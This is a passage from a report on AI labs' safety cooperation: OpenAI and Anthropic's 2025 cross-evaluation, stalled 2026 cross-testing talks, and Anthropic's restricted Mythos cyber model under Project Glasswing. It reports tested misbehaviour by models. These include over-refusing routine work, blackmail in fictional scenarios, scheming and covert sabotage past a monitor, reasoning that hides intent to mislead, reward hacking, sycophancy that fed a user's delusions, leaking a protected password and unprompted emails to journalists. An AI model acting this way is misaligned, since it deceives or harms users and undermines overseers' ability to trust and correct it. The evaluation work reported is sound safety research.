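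In the Forum's terms, this was a failure of incident reporting, and the Forum's channel was never meant to carry such a notice. But the episode also involved two capabilities of concern, hacking and autonomous action, so OpenAI could have warned the other members while it investigated. The public record does not show whether it did. If it did, five competitors may have known about the breach before the government whose system was breached. If it did not, the voluntary agreement failed to produce a warning in the kind of case it was written for.

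In November, Australia's government announced plans for an AI safety regulator rather than relying on goodwill. The regulator could impose significant penalties on companies that fail to notify it "rapidly" of cybersecurity incidents, Information Age reported. Ministers expect to put the underlying standards to parliament in 2027. Much will depend on how they define "rapidly", because the Forum wants time for thorough analysis, while OpenAI's month of analysis angered ministers.

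## OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models. This went further than sharing warnings through the Frontier Model Forum, where a company learns only what a rival decides to tell it. OpenAI and Anthropic published their findings in separate reports on August 27.

### How the exercise worked

The testing took place in June and early July. Anthropic tested OpenAI's general-purpose models GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, which are similar to o1. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company also ran its tests on its own models for comparison, so all six models went through both sets.

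All of these models were already available to the public. The testers used them through APIs, which let programmers send requests directly to a model, and so avoided the extra instructions and filters in products such as ChatGPT. Each company also relaxed some of the remaining filters around its models, as developers often do for government testers. An ordinary ChatGPT user might therefore have received less help with harmful requests than Anthropic's testers did.

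Each company chose its own tests. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) reports Anthropic's tests, which looked mainly for harmful inclinations, such as flattering users, helping them do harm, or trying to preserve the model itself. Anthropic also measured how well a model could sabotage a task without a monitor noticing. OpenAI (2025) tested whether models follow the right instructions when instructions conflict, resist attempts to bypass their safeguards, make up facts, and scheme, which means deceiving the people they work for. Both companies deliberately used difficult situations and did not estimate how often these arise in ordinary use.

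The companies shared their results with each other before publishing, to reduce the chance of misunderstandings. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, the evaluator that later placed staff inside OpenAI, helped arrange the exercise.

### What Anthropic found

Most of Anthropic's results came from an automated tester, a version of Claude Opus 4 without the usual refusals. Starting from 250 short instructions, it invented situations and talked to the model under test as a user. Each score averages about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns. Claude also scored the conversations, usually without being told which model had produced the text. Bowman and colleagues called the choice of instructions fairly arbitrary and warned that the scores mean nothing in themselves, although clear gaps between models generally reflect real differences in behaviour.

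The models differed most clearly in how readily they helped with misuse. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often gave detailed answers when simulated users asked for help obtaining nuclear materials, planning terrorist attacks and developing spyware. They also went along with more ordinary wrongdoing. In one conversation, GPT-4.1 advised a wealth management firm that wanted more fee income. For a 68-year-old retired widow who worried about market swings, it proposed putting 55% of her money into shares, including heavily leveraged funds and cryptocurrency, and 30% into other high-fee investments. This would have raised her annual fees from about 0.97% to between 2.6% and 3.2%.

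Claude Opus 4 did many of the same things but resisted more. Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 were the most cautious. This caution led o3 to refuse harmless or nearly harmless requests in about 4% of conversations, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4. As a simulated security assistant, o3 turned down routine engineering work. Anthropic also used a second automated tester, which chose its own attacks and tested each model 50 times. In those tests o3 did no better than the Claude models, so the ranking depended partly on which tool Anthropic used.

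All six models showed some sycophancy, that is, agreeing with users and praising them too much. Bowman and colleagues judged that every model except o3 struggled with it. In the worst cases, a model first urged a user with apparent delusions to seek help, then began to encourage the delusions a few turns later, after the user had ignored the advice. Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 did this most. When a simulated cancer patient claimed that her oncologist was poisoning her, even o3 advised her on how to document the evidence, and it expressed no doubt as the story grew to include several murders and witness protection.

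Anthropic also used fictional scenarios in which a model could choose to blackmail someone. OpenAI's o3 did so in 9% of attempts and o4-mini in 1%. Anthropic had to modify the scenarios for these two models, so their figures are not comparable with those for the other four. Bowman and colleagues thought such tests could show that a model is capable of blackmail under some conditions, but could not measure how badly it behaves compared with other models.

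Anthropic's researchers concluded that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini were at least as well aligned overall as Anthropic's own models, and found none of the six models they tested egregiously misaligned.

### What OpenAI found

A company that builds a product on a language model gives it instructions that are supposed to take priority over anything a user types. OpenAI tested whether models keep to this priority by giving them a secret password and sending messages that tried to extract it. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all scored a perfect 1.000. On a harder version, the Claude models matched or slightly beat OpenAI's reasoning models. In one case, though, Opus 4 recognised the trick, reasoned that it should give nothing away, and then repeated the password while explaining why it shouldn't reveal it.

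The Claude models also did best when a user kept pressing the model to break its instructions, but the scoring was crude. In one conversation, the model was told to speak only in poems, and the user said a friend seemed to be having a severe allergic reaction. Every model stopped writing poems and gave plain first-aid advice. The test counted this as a failure, although OpenAI pointed out that it was the right thing to do.

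Automatic scoring caused more trouble in the tests of resistance to attacks. OpenAI asked each model 60 forbidden questions in roughly 20 variations. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 scored a little below o3 and o4-mini, but after reading many of the answers, OpenAI concluded that most of the difference came from grading errors. For example, one request came from a landlord who wanted to turn away families and disabled people without breaking the law. Sonnet 4 refused and passed. Opus 4 explained how to screen tenants fairly and what the law requires, which the grader counted as a successful attack. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did clearly worse than the four reasoning models, and grading errors did not explain that gap.

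In the tests for hallucination, or invented facts, the Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions. OpenAI's reasoning models declined far less often, by almost a factor of ten in a test about real people. o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers in that test, but it also made more errors. OpenAI had switched off web search for these tests, and all the models did extremely well when they could look things up.

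The Claude models often refused to answer, and many of the answers they did give were wrong. Opus 4 refused 62% of questions about music and entertainment, answered 19% correctly and got 19% wrong. Sonnet 4 refused 81%, answered about 5% correctly and got about 14% wrong. In a general quiz of short factual questions, the ratio of right to wrong answers was about the same for the Claude models and o3. They differed mainly in how often they were willing to guess, and whether guessing more is better depends on how much a wrong answer harms the user.

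OpenAI tested for scheming with 13 scenarios it had developed with Apollo, running each one 100 times per model. In one, a model could sabotage a measurement to avoid losing research funding. Average scheming rates were below 25% for every model, according to Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?*. Sonnet 4 and o3 had the lowest rates, while o4-mini and Opus 4 with reasoning did worse. OpenAI found almost no difference between the two companies' models.

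These scores are now out of date. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and the companies have replaced their models several times since, most recently with GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. The start-up Gray Swan tested these three for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Astra did this in 0.8% of cases across 25 scenarios and the two Claude models in 4.1%, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. Gray Swan's tests differ from the 2025 ones, so comparing the results cannot show whether the companies' models have improved.

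### How much a second tester adds

Suppose a model has 100 flaws and each company's tests would catch 70 of them. If the companies' misses are independent, the second company catches 70% of the 30 flaws the first missed, which adds 21 for a total of 91. If both miss the same flaws, the total stays at 70. In general, they catch 70 + 30*c* flaws together, where *c* is the share of the first company's misses that the second catches.

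| Share of the first company's misses that the second catches | Flaws both companies catch | Flaws at least one catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (identical blind spots) | 70 | 70 |
| 30% | 61 | 79 |
| 70% (independent misses) | 49 | 91 |
| 100% (no shared blind spots) | 40 | 100 |

Two companies' lists of flaws can match perfectly even when both are incomplete. In the first row, both companies find the same 70 flaws and miss the same 30. A second test is most useful when its results are surprising.

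In 2025, both companies' tests showed that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gave in to harmful requests more readily than o3. OpenAI wrote that its own tests had already found its reasoning models stronger, and that the weaknesses Anthropic identified generally matched its existing research priorities. OpenAI has a motive to say it already knew about its models' faults, but the agreement between the two sets of tests supports its account. The companies also use similar tests, with invented situations and AI graders, and Opus 4 and o3 sometimes worked out that they were being tested. If models behave better when they notice, both companies will miss the same misbehaviour.

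Other results look more independent of each other. In Anthropic's tests, o3 refused too much and Sonnet 4 hardly ever did, whereas in OpenAI's tests the Claude models refused most of the hard factual questions and o3 answered them. These findings are compatible because Anthropic measured excessive caution about harm and OpenAI measured unwillingness to answer when unsure. Anthropic also tested for behaviours that OpenAI had not made a priority, such as models reporting wrongdoing to outsiders on their own initiative. In one simulation, GPT-4.1 controlled a city's water supply during a drought and emailed journalists when executives tried to restore favourable treatment for luxury hotels.

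The true value of *c* was probably well above zero for unusual behaviour and lower for help with obvious misuse. The reports don't allow a better estimate, because neither company listed which of the other's findings were new to it. Before a future exchange, each company could seal a list of the flaws it already knew about in its own models. Comparing that list with the other company's findings would show how much the outside testing had added.

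### What the companies changed

The models tested were all already public, so the exercise could not affect their release. Bowman and colleagues found this somewhat reassuring, because models that had been in use for some time were unlikely to produce major surprises. A developer deciding whether to release a new model has no such record of public use to rely on.

Later models could still have benefited from the tests. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in early August, about a month after the testing ended, and reported that the model was substantially less sycophantic, invented fewer facts and was harder to misuse. It credited part of the progress on misuse to a new training method called Safe Completions. Anthropic tested its next model, Opus 4.1, after the exercise and found significant progress on misuse and moderate progress on sycophancy. It had also changed the standing instructions it gives its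 models, which it expected to reduce sycophancy for many users.

These improvements match the faults that the cross-tests found, but neither company attributed a particular change to the other's findings. A month is also a short time to retrain a model, and OpenAI said it was already working on sycophancy. On the public evidence, the exercise didn't delay, restrict or stop any release.

The exercise had a clearer effect on the companies' tests than on their release decisions. Anthropic reported that testing OpenAI's models had helped it improve its own tools, and OpenAI re-examined some of its evaluations. Better tests may have influenced later release decisions, but outsiders can't trace the connection.

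The companies drew different lessons about repeating the exercise. OpenAI found the evaluations mostly straightforward to run and thought more standardized testing software would make them easier. Bowman and colleagues wrote that such close coordination takes substantial effort, and expected it to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing. They saw more promise in publishing test materials for anyone to use, as Anthropic has done with several of its tests. Public tests reach more developers, but a developer can train its model to pass them, which is harder to do with a rival's private tests.

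### Unfamiliar models and home-made tests

A developer knows its own models much better than a competitor's. Anthropic ran many of its tests in software built for Claude. This software handled tools such as file access through plain text instead of OpenAI's own mechanism. GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with these tools in about 6% of conversations, often by saying they would use a tool and then stopping. Anthropic blamed its own set-up for these mistakes. It also left out o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model at the time, because the model was incompatible with the software.

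A poor set-up can make a rival's model look safer than it is. In the sabotage test, each model had an ordinary task and a secret harmful one, and had to complete both without alerting a monitor. The Claude models succeeded much more often than OpenAI's, so OpenAI's models could appear less able to deceive a monitor. Anthropic attributed most of this difference to its own software, which discarded the models' hidden reasoning between steps and so handicapped models that rely on it.

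The tests that each company built itself tended to favour the other company's models. OpenAI had built its scheming scenarios, and collected the prompts for one of the instruction tests, by looking for failures in its own smaller reasoning models. Claude may have had weaknesses that nobody at OpenAI had thought to look for. Anthropic had likewise built its blackmail scenarios around Claude's known faults.

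Anthropic tested its Claude models with extended reasoning switched off, while OpenAI left it on in most tests and found that this made Opus 4 scheme more. Anthropic also had less access to the models' reasoning. It could not use any of its tests that depend on reading a model's private reasoning, while OpenAI's report quotes Claude's at length. OpenAI noticed that when o3 planned to lie, its reasoning typically included a plain statement of the plan, whereas Opus 4's tended to avoid such language even while it misled people. This difference matters for anyone who hopes to catch deception by reading a model's reasoning, and OpenAI found it because it could compare both models.

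### Competition and trust

Both companies warned against using the results to rank their models, and each published findings favourable to the other. Anthropic rated o3 highly, and OpenAI reported that Claude followed instructions best. OpenAI nonetheless used its report to promote GPT-5, which Anthropic had not tested. Journalists treated the results partly as a buying guide, and VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* used them to advise companies choosing models. A year later Mint summarised the exercise as showing that Anthropic's models were more likely to deceive testers about breaking rules, and OpenAI's more likely to help with harmful requests. The claim about harmful requests broadly fits Anthropic's findings, but the claim about deception is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's conclusion that the two companies' models schemed at almost the same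 rate. If a company loses customers because of such summaries, it has less reason to take part again.

Around August 1, 2025, before the companies published their results, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's API access to Claude. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) reports that OpenAI's technical staff had been using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, ahead of the launch of GPT-5. Anthropic's terms bar customers from using Claude to build a competing product, according to a WIRED passage in Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation*. OpenAI replied that comparing its models with a rival's was standard industry practice and helped improve safety.

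Anthropic said it would still give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations, The American Bazaar reported. *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models* reports that Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, told TechCrunch the dispute had nothing to do with the joint tests, and that Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic wanted OpenAI's safety researchers to keep their access. OpenAI's staff had compared Claude with their own models on coding, writing and safety. Limiting access to safety work is hard to enforce, though, because a test of how well a rival's model refuses dangerous requests can guide both a safety team and a product team, and the company that supplies the access sees only the requests sent to its model.

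The answers are valuable too, because a tester could use them to copy the model by distillation, which both companies have been trying to stop through the Forum. Stan reported that trade secrets were a worry in the companies' dealings with independent evaluators. They are a greater worry with a competitor, which could make better use of them.

### The agreement of 2026

In 2026 the two companies discussed a legally binding agreement to test each other's models, The Information reported on September 21 in *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. Each would get API access to the other's commercial models, look for vulnerabilities and hidden dangers, and promise not to keep the other's data. The proposal did not cover unreleased models, according to 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a Chinese summary of the report.

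News outlets disagreed about how far the talks had gone. The next day, Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, described them as still in progress, as Mint did. A more detailed report by the Korean broadcaster SBS, *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진*, gives an earlier date, placing the lawyers' work on the final terms in early 2026. It cites a person familiar with the talks who said it was unclear whether the companies had concluded the deal before OpenAI's unreleased model breached Hugging Face in July. Both companies declined to comment. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, wrote that they had abandoned the agreement for unknown reasons after reaching the contract stage, but took this from another outlet's summary of the coverage.

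The Information's headline is in the past tense, which suggests the talks had stopped. As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that the companies signed the agreement or tested any model under it.

Signing the agreement would have solved some of the problems of 2025. A contract could state that safety testing does not breach the terms of service, which would protect the testing from disputes like the one over Claude Code. The promise not to keep data addresses the fear of copying, but it could make the tests harder to check if it required testers to delete the models' answers. The 2025 reports are persuasive partly because they quote long conversations, and OpenAI found its grading errors by rereading answers.

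But the agreement would have had the same weakness as the 2025 exercise. It covered only models already on sale, so it would not have applied to the model that breached Hugging Face. An outside tester such as Gray Swan can already examine public models without a pact between their makers. A rival's main advantages over such a tester would be its private tests and, if the companies agreed to it again, relaxed filters.

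Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the developer xAI, has proposed that AI developers test each other's models before release instead of after. In July 2026 he suggested regular safety calls between the leading companies, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*. In September he proposed that xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and several Chinese companies give one another early API access, run their own tests on each other's coming models, and warn the public about faults the developer had not fixed, according to Infobae's *Elon Musk destaca a Anthropic frente a OpenAI* (2026). Musk acknowledged that competing labs had not accepted the idea, according to La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos*.

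Competitors have a good reason to search hard for faults, which a company's own staff may lack. They also have a reason to exaggerate them, particularly in the week before a launch. Musk's answer to developers who might ignore a rival's warning is legal liability, since a company that did so and then caused harm would face enormous claims. Ehsan argues that this liability may lead companies to refuse to take part, because a competitor's warning creates a written record that lawyers can use later. On this view, cross-testing can only last if it is compulsory for everyone. The argument is plausible, but the companies have not explained why they did not announce a deal, and liability is only one possible reason.

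SBS reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei worried that this kind of cooperation between leading companies might violate antitrust law. Ehsan adds that two dominant companies vouching for each other's models could make it harder for smaller ones to compete without making anyone much safer. In November OpenAI signed its testing agreements with four independent organisations instead of a rival. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that one of them, Apollo, will see some models before release, which the proposed deal with Anthropic would not have allowed.

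## Claude Mythos Preview: restricted release through Project Glasswing

Claude Mythos Preview was a general-purpose model that was unusually good at breaking into software, and on April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that it did not plan to offer it to the public. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to organisations that maintain important software, including competitors such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, so that they could fix flaws in their own software before attackers had a comparable tool. The programme was not meant to test the model's safety.

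### What the tests showed

An attacker needs to find a flaw in a program and then write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to do harm, such as taking control of the machine. Anthropic's earlier models were much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers tested the new model. They put a program and its source code on an isolated machine, gave the model a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a security flaw, and let it work. Each copy of the model concentrated on a different file, and a final copy judged whether each reported flaw was real and worth attention.

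The model found thousands of flaws that the software's developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine over the internet. The thousand runs on OpenBSD that found it cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings.

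Mythos Preview improved on earlier models even more at writing exploits. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best model until then, had turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times. The test was easier than a real attack because it left out the sandbox, the barrier that stops a hijacked web page from reaching the rest of the computer. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its main report on the model's abilities and risks, almost every successful run also relied on the same two flaws. But in separate work, the model wrote a browser exploit that chained four flaws and escaped the sandbox. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning.

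Outside testers got an early version of Claude Mythos Preview before the announcement. It was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert more than ten hours. It failed in a simulated industrial control system and found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox. Because the simulated networks had no active defenders, Anthropic concluded only that the model could attack small, poorly protected business networks on its own. Anthropic also warned that the model did better with a larger budget, so the test results are a minimum estimate of its ability. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also found a significant improvement on attacks with many steps.

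Outsiders could check little of the rest in April, because developers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws and describing the others would have helped attackers. Anthropic published cryptographic hashes (short fingerprints) of its unpublished reports and promised to release each report after the flaw was fixed. Anyone can then confirm that Anthropic had the report in April, but until then nobody can tell from the hash how serious the flaw is. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026), the programmer Simon Willison traced the patch for one of the fixed flaws, in OpenBSD, and found that the code around it was indeed 27 years old.

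### From the results to the restriction

Anthropic argues in the system card that defenders should have the model first, because the skill that lets them find and fix flaws also lets attackers exploit those flaws, and broad access would speed up attacks. Carlini and colleagues add a reason why a head start might be enough. When fuzzers, programs that bombard software with random input until it crashes, became widely used, people feared they would help attackers. They did, but they are now a standard tool of defence. The researchers expected language models to follow the same path eventually, but with a dangerous period first if developers released them carelessly.

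Anthropic's staff worried most about the model's ability to build complete attacks, according to *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). In April, no public test was hard enough to measure this. Two academic tests that appeared over the following month supported Anthropic's judgement. In one, ExploitGym, models try to exploit 898 flaws that developers have since patched. Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 cases and Opus 4.6 in 15. Anthropic ran these trials itself, though university researchers led the design of the test. Mythos Preview was one of two models that could often write exploits for the core of the Linux operating system, so its lead over competitors was smaller than its lead over Anthropic's older models.

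Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the restriction, according to a footnote in the system card. Under that policy, Anthropic had assessed the risks from chemical and biological weapons, misbehaviour by the model, and the automation of AI research, but not hacking, and had concluded that catastrophic risk remained low. Anthropic held back a product its policy would have let it sell, which is some evidence that its concern was sincere. But because the policy did not require the restriction, no rule specified what evidence would end it. OpenAI had left the same gap with GPT-2 in 2019. In *Claude Mythos*, thezvi called Mythos the first model since GPT-2 that a company initially withheld from the public entirely. In thezvi's view, OpenAI had acted out of general caution, whereas releasing Mythos would have given attackers working exploits for almost all software.

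### Partners and terms

*Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's April 7 announcement, names eleven partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. Many of them had already been using the model for several weeks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. OpenAI was not named, though Willison thought it should have been because its models already had a reputation for finding flaws.

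Partners could use the model only for cybersecurity, for example to search their own code or simulate attacks on their own systems. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. After that, partners would pay $25 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic also gave $4 million to organisations that support open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain.

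Anthropic monitored use with automated classifiers that look for signs of misuse, such as someone building a computer worm. It did not use them to block anything, because that would have stopped much of the partners' intended work. The main protection was therefore the choice of partners. The partners agreed to share what they learned with each other as far as they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

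### What the partners found

After 45 days, on May 22, Anthropic reported in its first *Project Glasswing* (2026) update that it and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which runs much of the internet's infrastructure, had found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical, and judged the model's false-alarm rate better than that of human testers. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version. Partners supplied these numbers, and Anthropic could not publish the details that would let others check them.

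The evidence on open-source software is better because, after using the model to scan more than 1,000 projects, Anthropic paid independent security firms to examine a sample.

| Open-source flaws, as of May 22 | Number |
|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Of these, checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| High or critical flaws reported to maintainers | 530 |
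| Patched | 75 |

About 91% of the flaws that people checked were real, but only 62% deserved the model's severity rating. Another 28% were real but less serious than the model had rated them. Anthropic had published a stronger result in April, when contractors agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of 198 reports. The two samples may have contained different mixtures of flaws, but the later one is almost nine times larger. From the later sample, Anthropic estimated that the scan had already found nearly 3,900 serious flaws. This estimate assumes that the unchecked findings would be confirmed at the same rate as the checked ones.

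The last two rows of the table show that patching fell behind reporting. Maintainers had patched one in seven of the 530 serious flaws reported to them. The 530 include some that Anthropic passed on unchecked at the maintainers' request. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Part of the backlog existed because the usual 90 days for fixing a flaw before publication had not run out. But companies that repaired their own code moved much faster, using Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. The main shortage was of people to verify reports and write patches for software that nobody is paid to maintain.

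### When wider release becomes safe

An attacker can use a flaw until the people running the software install a patch, even if a defender has already found it. An extra month of restriction therefore helps only as far as people install patches in that month, however many new flaws the model finds. Attackers can also study a patch to find the flaw it fixes. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Mythos needed 31 minutes to write an exploit for a flaw in Windows that was already public. People who take weeks to install updates are less protected against such a model than against a human attacker who needs days to write an exploit.

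By October, partners had reported at least 129,000 verified flaws found between April and July, and Anthropic's open-source scans had added about 5,500. More than 33,000 of these flaws were of high or critical severity. Developers had released just over 9,300 patches, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*. That is about 7% of the number of flaws, a rough figure because one patch can fix several flaws and the data came from only 33 organisations. When Anthropic started a further programme for power grids, water systems and open-source software on October 8, it wrote that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough (Anthropic, 2026).

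Waiting for defenders to finish would thus have taken longer than Anthropic's lead was likely to last. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2, 2026), Anthropic predicted that many other developers would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. OpenAI announced similar abilities in its Astra model three months later. Anthropic had already written on May 22 that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to stop serious misuse of such a model, and that it would make one generally available once it had them. Glasswing's results showed that patching alone would not make release safe any time soon, but they could not show whether the safeguards were strong enough, because they measured how well the model found flaws and not how well filters prevented misuse.

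### General release beside a restricted version

The June 2 announcement added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including more from power, water, healthcare and communications. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Anthropic chose them based on the damage an attack on them could do, and estimated that for most of them, an attack could affect more than 100 million people. The Financial Times reported that Samsung and NATO were included, according to 9to5Mac (2026). In the same announcement, Anthropic repeated that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet developed the safeguards needed for general release.

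One week later, on June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone and declared its safeguards robust enough. It has not explained what changed in that week. The filters may have been almost ready, since ITPro reported that Anthropic had tried new ones on the weaker Opus 4.7, and Anthropic had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the problem in the month before the launch. But Anthropic had not published the standard its safeguards had to meet, so outsiders could not tell whether the safeguards had just become good enough or the standard had changed.

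Before this release, Anthropic offered rewards to outsiders who could find a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden help. More than 1,000 hours of attempts produced none. Anthropic disclosed at launch that UK AISI had made progress towards one in a brief test. The company reasoned that nobody can rule out such jailbreaks, so the aim should be to make them slow and expensive enough to catch. It also began keeping business customers' data for 30 days to look for attacks.

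When Fable 5's classifiers detect a request about hacking, most biology or chemistry topics, or copying the model, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead. At first, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Glasswing partners got Claude Mythos 5, the version without the cyber safeguards, at less than half the price of Mythos Preview.

Three days after the launch, the US government's order concerning foreign nationals led Anthropic to shut both versions down. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. On June 26 the Commerce Department allowed selected American organisations to use it again but kept its restrictions on Fable 5, Fortune (2026) reported. Fable 5 returned on July 1. In this case, the government accepted limiting access to selected users sooner than it accepted relying on filters.

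In August, Anthropic added a third arrangement, in which customers get the model's results but can't give it instructions. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argued that a person who receives only a suggested patch or a security alert can do much less harm than one who can steer the model. Anthropic's code-scanning product began using Mythos 5 this way, and security companies started building the model into their own products.

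On October 6, Anthropic merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which had given vetted security workers looser safeguards on weaker models. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes the three resulting tiers. It also reports how Opus 5.5 performed on ten simulated attacks, with five attempts at each, under the filters for each kind of user.

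| Access | Who can have it | Result of 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| General | Anyone | All blocked at the first request |
| Defense | Security teams, open-source maintainers, researchers with a record of reporting flaws | 46 blocked at some point, 4 succeeded |
| Red Team | Organisations that test systems with permission | None blocked, 34 succeeded |
| Specialized | A few organisations that test systems such as power grids, including the Glasswing partners | Not reported |

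The 34 successes are 68% of the attempts, about what Opus 5.5 scores on this test without safeguards. The filters in the second-highest tier therefore did nothing to stop these attacks, and protection depended on vetting and monitoring. Ransomware and tests of high-risk safety systems are still blocked there. Anthropic has since kept the same division, offering its current model to the public as Fable 5.2 and to vetted organisations as the version described in *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

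### Who took part in the decisions

Partners supplied much evidence, but nothing public shows that any of them helped decide whether Anthropic released a model. In the system card, Anthropic presents the April restriction as its own decision, based on its own tests. It said discussions with governments and the software industry shaped the June expansion. The partners' reports also seem to have pushed it towards paying for patching as well as searching, for instance through a $35 million fund for open-source security in August. Anthropic based the general release on its view of its safeguards.

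There is a case for keeping partners out of that decision. A security company with early access benefits while its competitors lack it, so it has a reason to recommend caution. Google, Microsoft and Amazon have a further interest because they sell AI models themselves. They also had no mandate to judge whether the unreleased rival model was safe. They used it to examine their own software, which showed them some of what it could do.

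Amazon, one of the partners, indirectly affected a release when its report led to the June shutdown. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) does not explain how the report reached the government. Anthropic objected that recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak would stop new releases across the industry if the same standard applied to everyone. It is developing its severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which is the closest the partners have come to helping set a rule for release.

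The US government takes part in decisions about access. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that he had determined that safeguards were sufficient for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, according to Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*. Since October, Anthropic and the government have jointly reviewed applicants for the top tier.

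### Objections to selective access

The main complaint is that a private company chose who would be safer. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products, were partners from the start, while competing vendors had to ask. Anthropic could reply that fixing a flaw in Windows or Linux protects all their users, including the partners' competitors, and that any quick choice would have been somewhat arbitrary. This is convincing for makers of widely used software but much less so for security vendors, because access partly benefits the products they sell. The October tiers improved matters by publishing who qualifies, but Anthropic still judges the applications.

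Another objection is that the restriction was good business. Willison noted that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz, though he thought the caution was justified this time. Axios observed that selective access let the companies limit dangerous skills and earn money from them while they considered going public. The $100 million in credits probably cost Anthropic less, since it set the token price. But nine weeks without general sales of its best model must have cost it revenue, and some of the evidence for the model's abilities comes from outside Anthropic.

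Those without access have the strongest complaint. In June, when Anthropic had admitted about 200 organisations, it acknowledged that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need the most advanced tools. Individual researchers still cannot join the Red Team tier, and according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page, nobody on its free plan can join at all. In October, Anthropic began offering free scans to open-source projects. These help the volunteers who most lack money, but more reports are of limited use to a maintainer who already cannot keep up.

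OpenAI released GPT-5.5 generally and gave vetted security researchers a version with fewer guardrails for finding flaws, studying malicious software and reverse-engineering attacks. Anthropic withheld its whole model at first and added a public version nine weeks later. By June, both companies were selling a guarded model to everyone and a looser one to defenders they had approved. OpenAI's approach gave ordinary customers the benefits sooner, but it relied on filters from the first day and gave defenders no period in which only they had the stronger model. Each company vets its own users, so an organisation rejected by one can apply to the other.

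In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body of companies and public institutions might be the best place for this work in the medium term. Six months later, Anthropic had made Glasswing part of a programme it runs itself.

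## A common standards body and the White House accord

Anthropic's suggestion of an independent body resembled a larger proposal that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published on July 14, 2026. Hassabis wanted a new organisation to test the most capable models before release, and eventually to bar those that failed from the US market. By December the proposal had shrunk to a private plan by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic that included no such power, and six companies had signed a looser accord at the White House.

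### Hassabis's proposal

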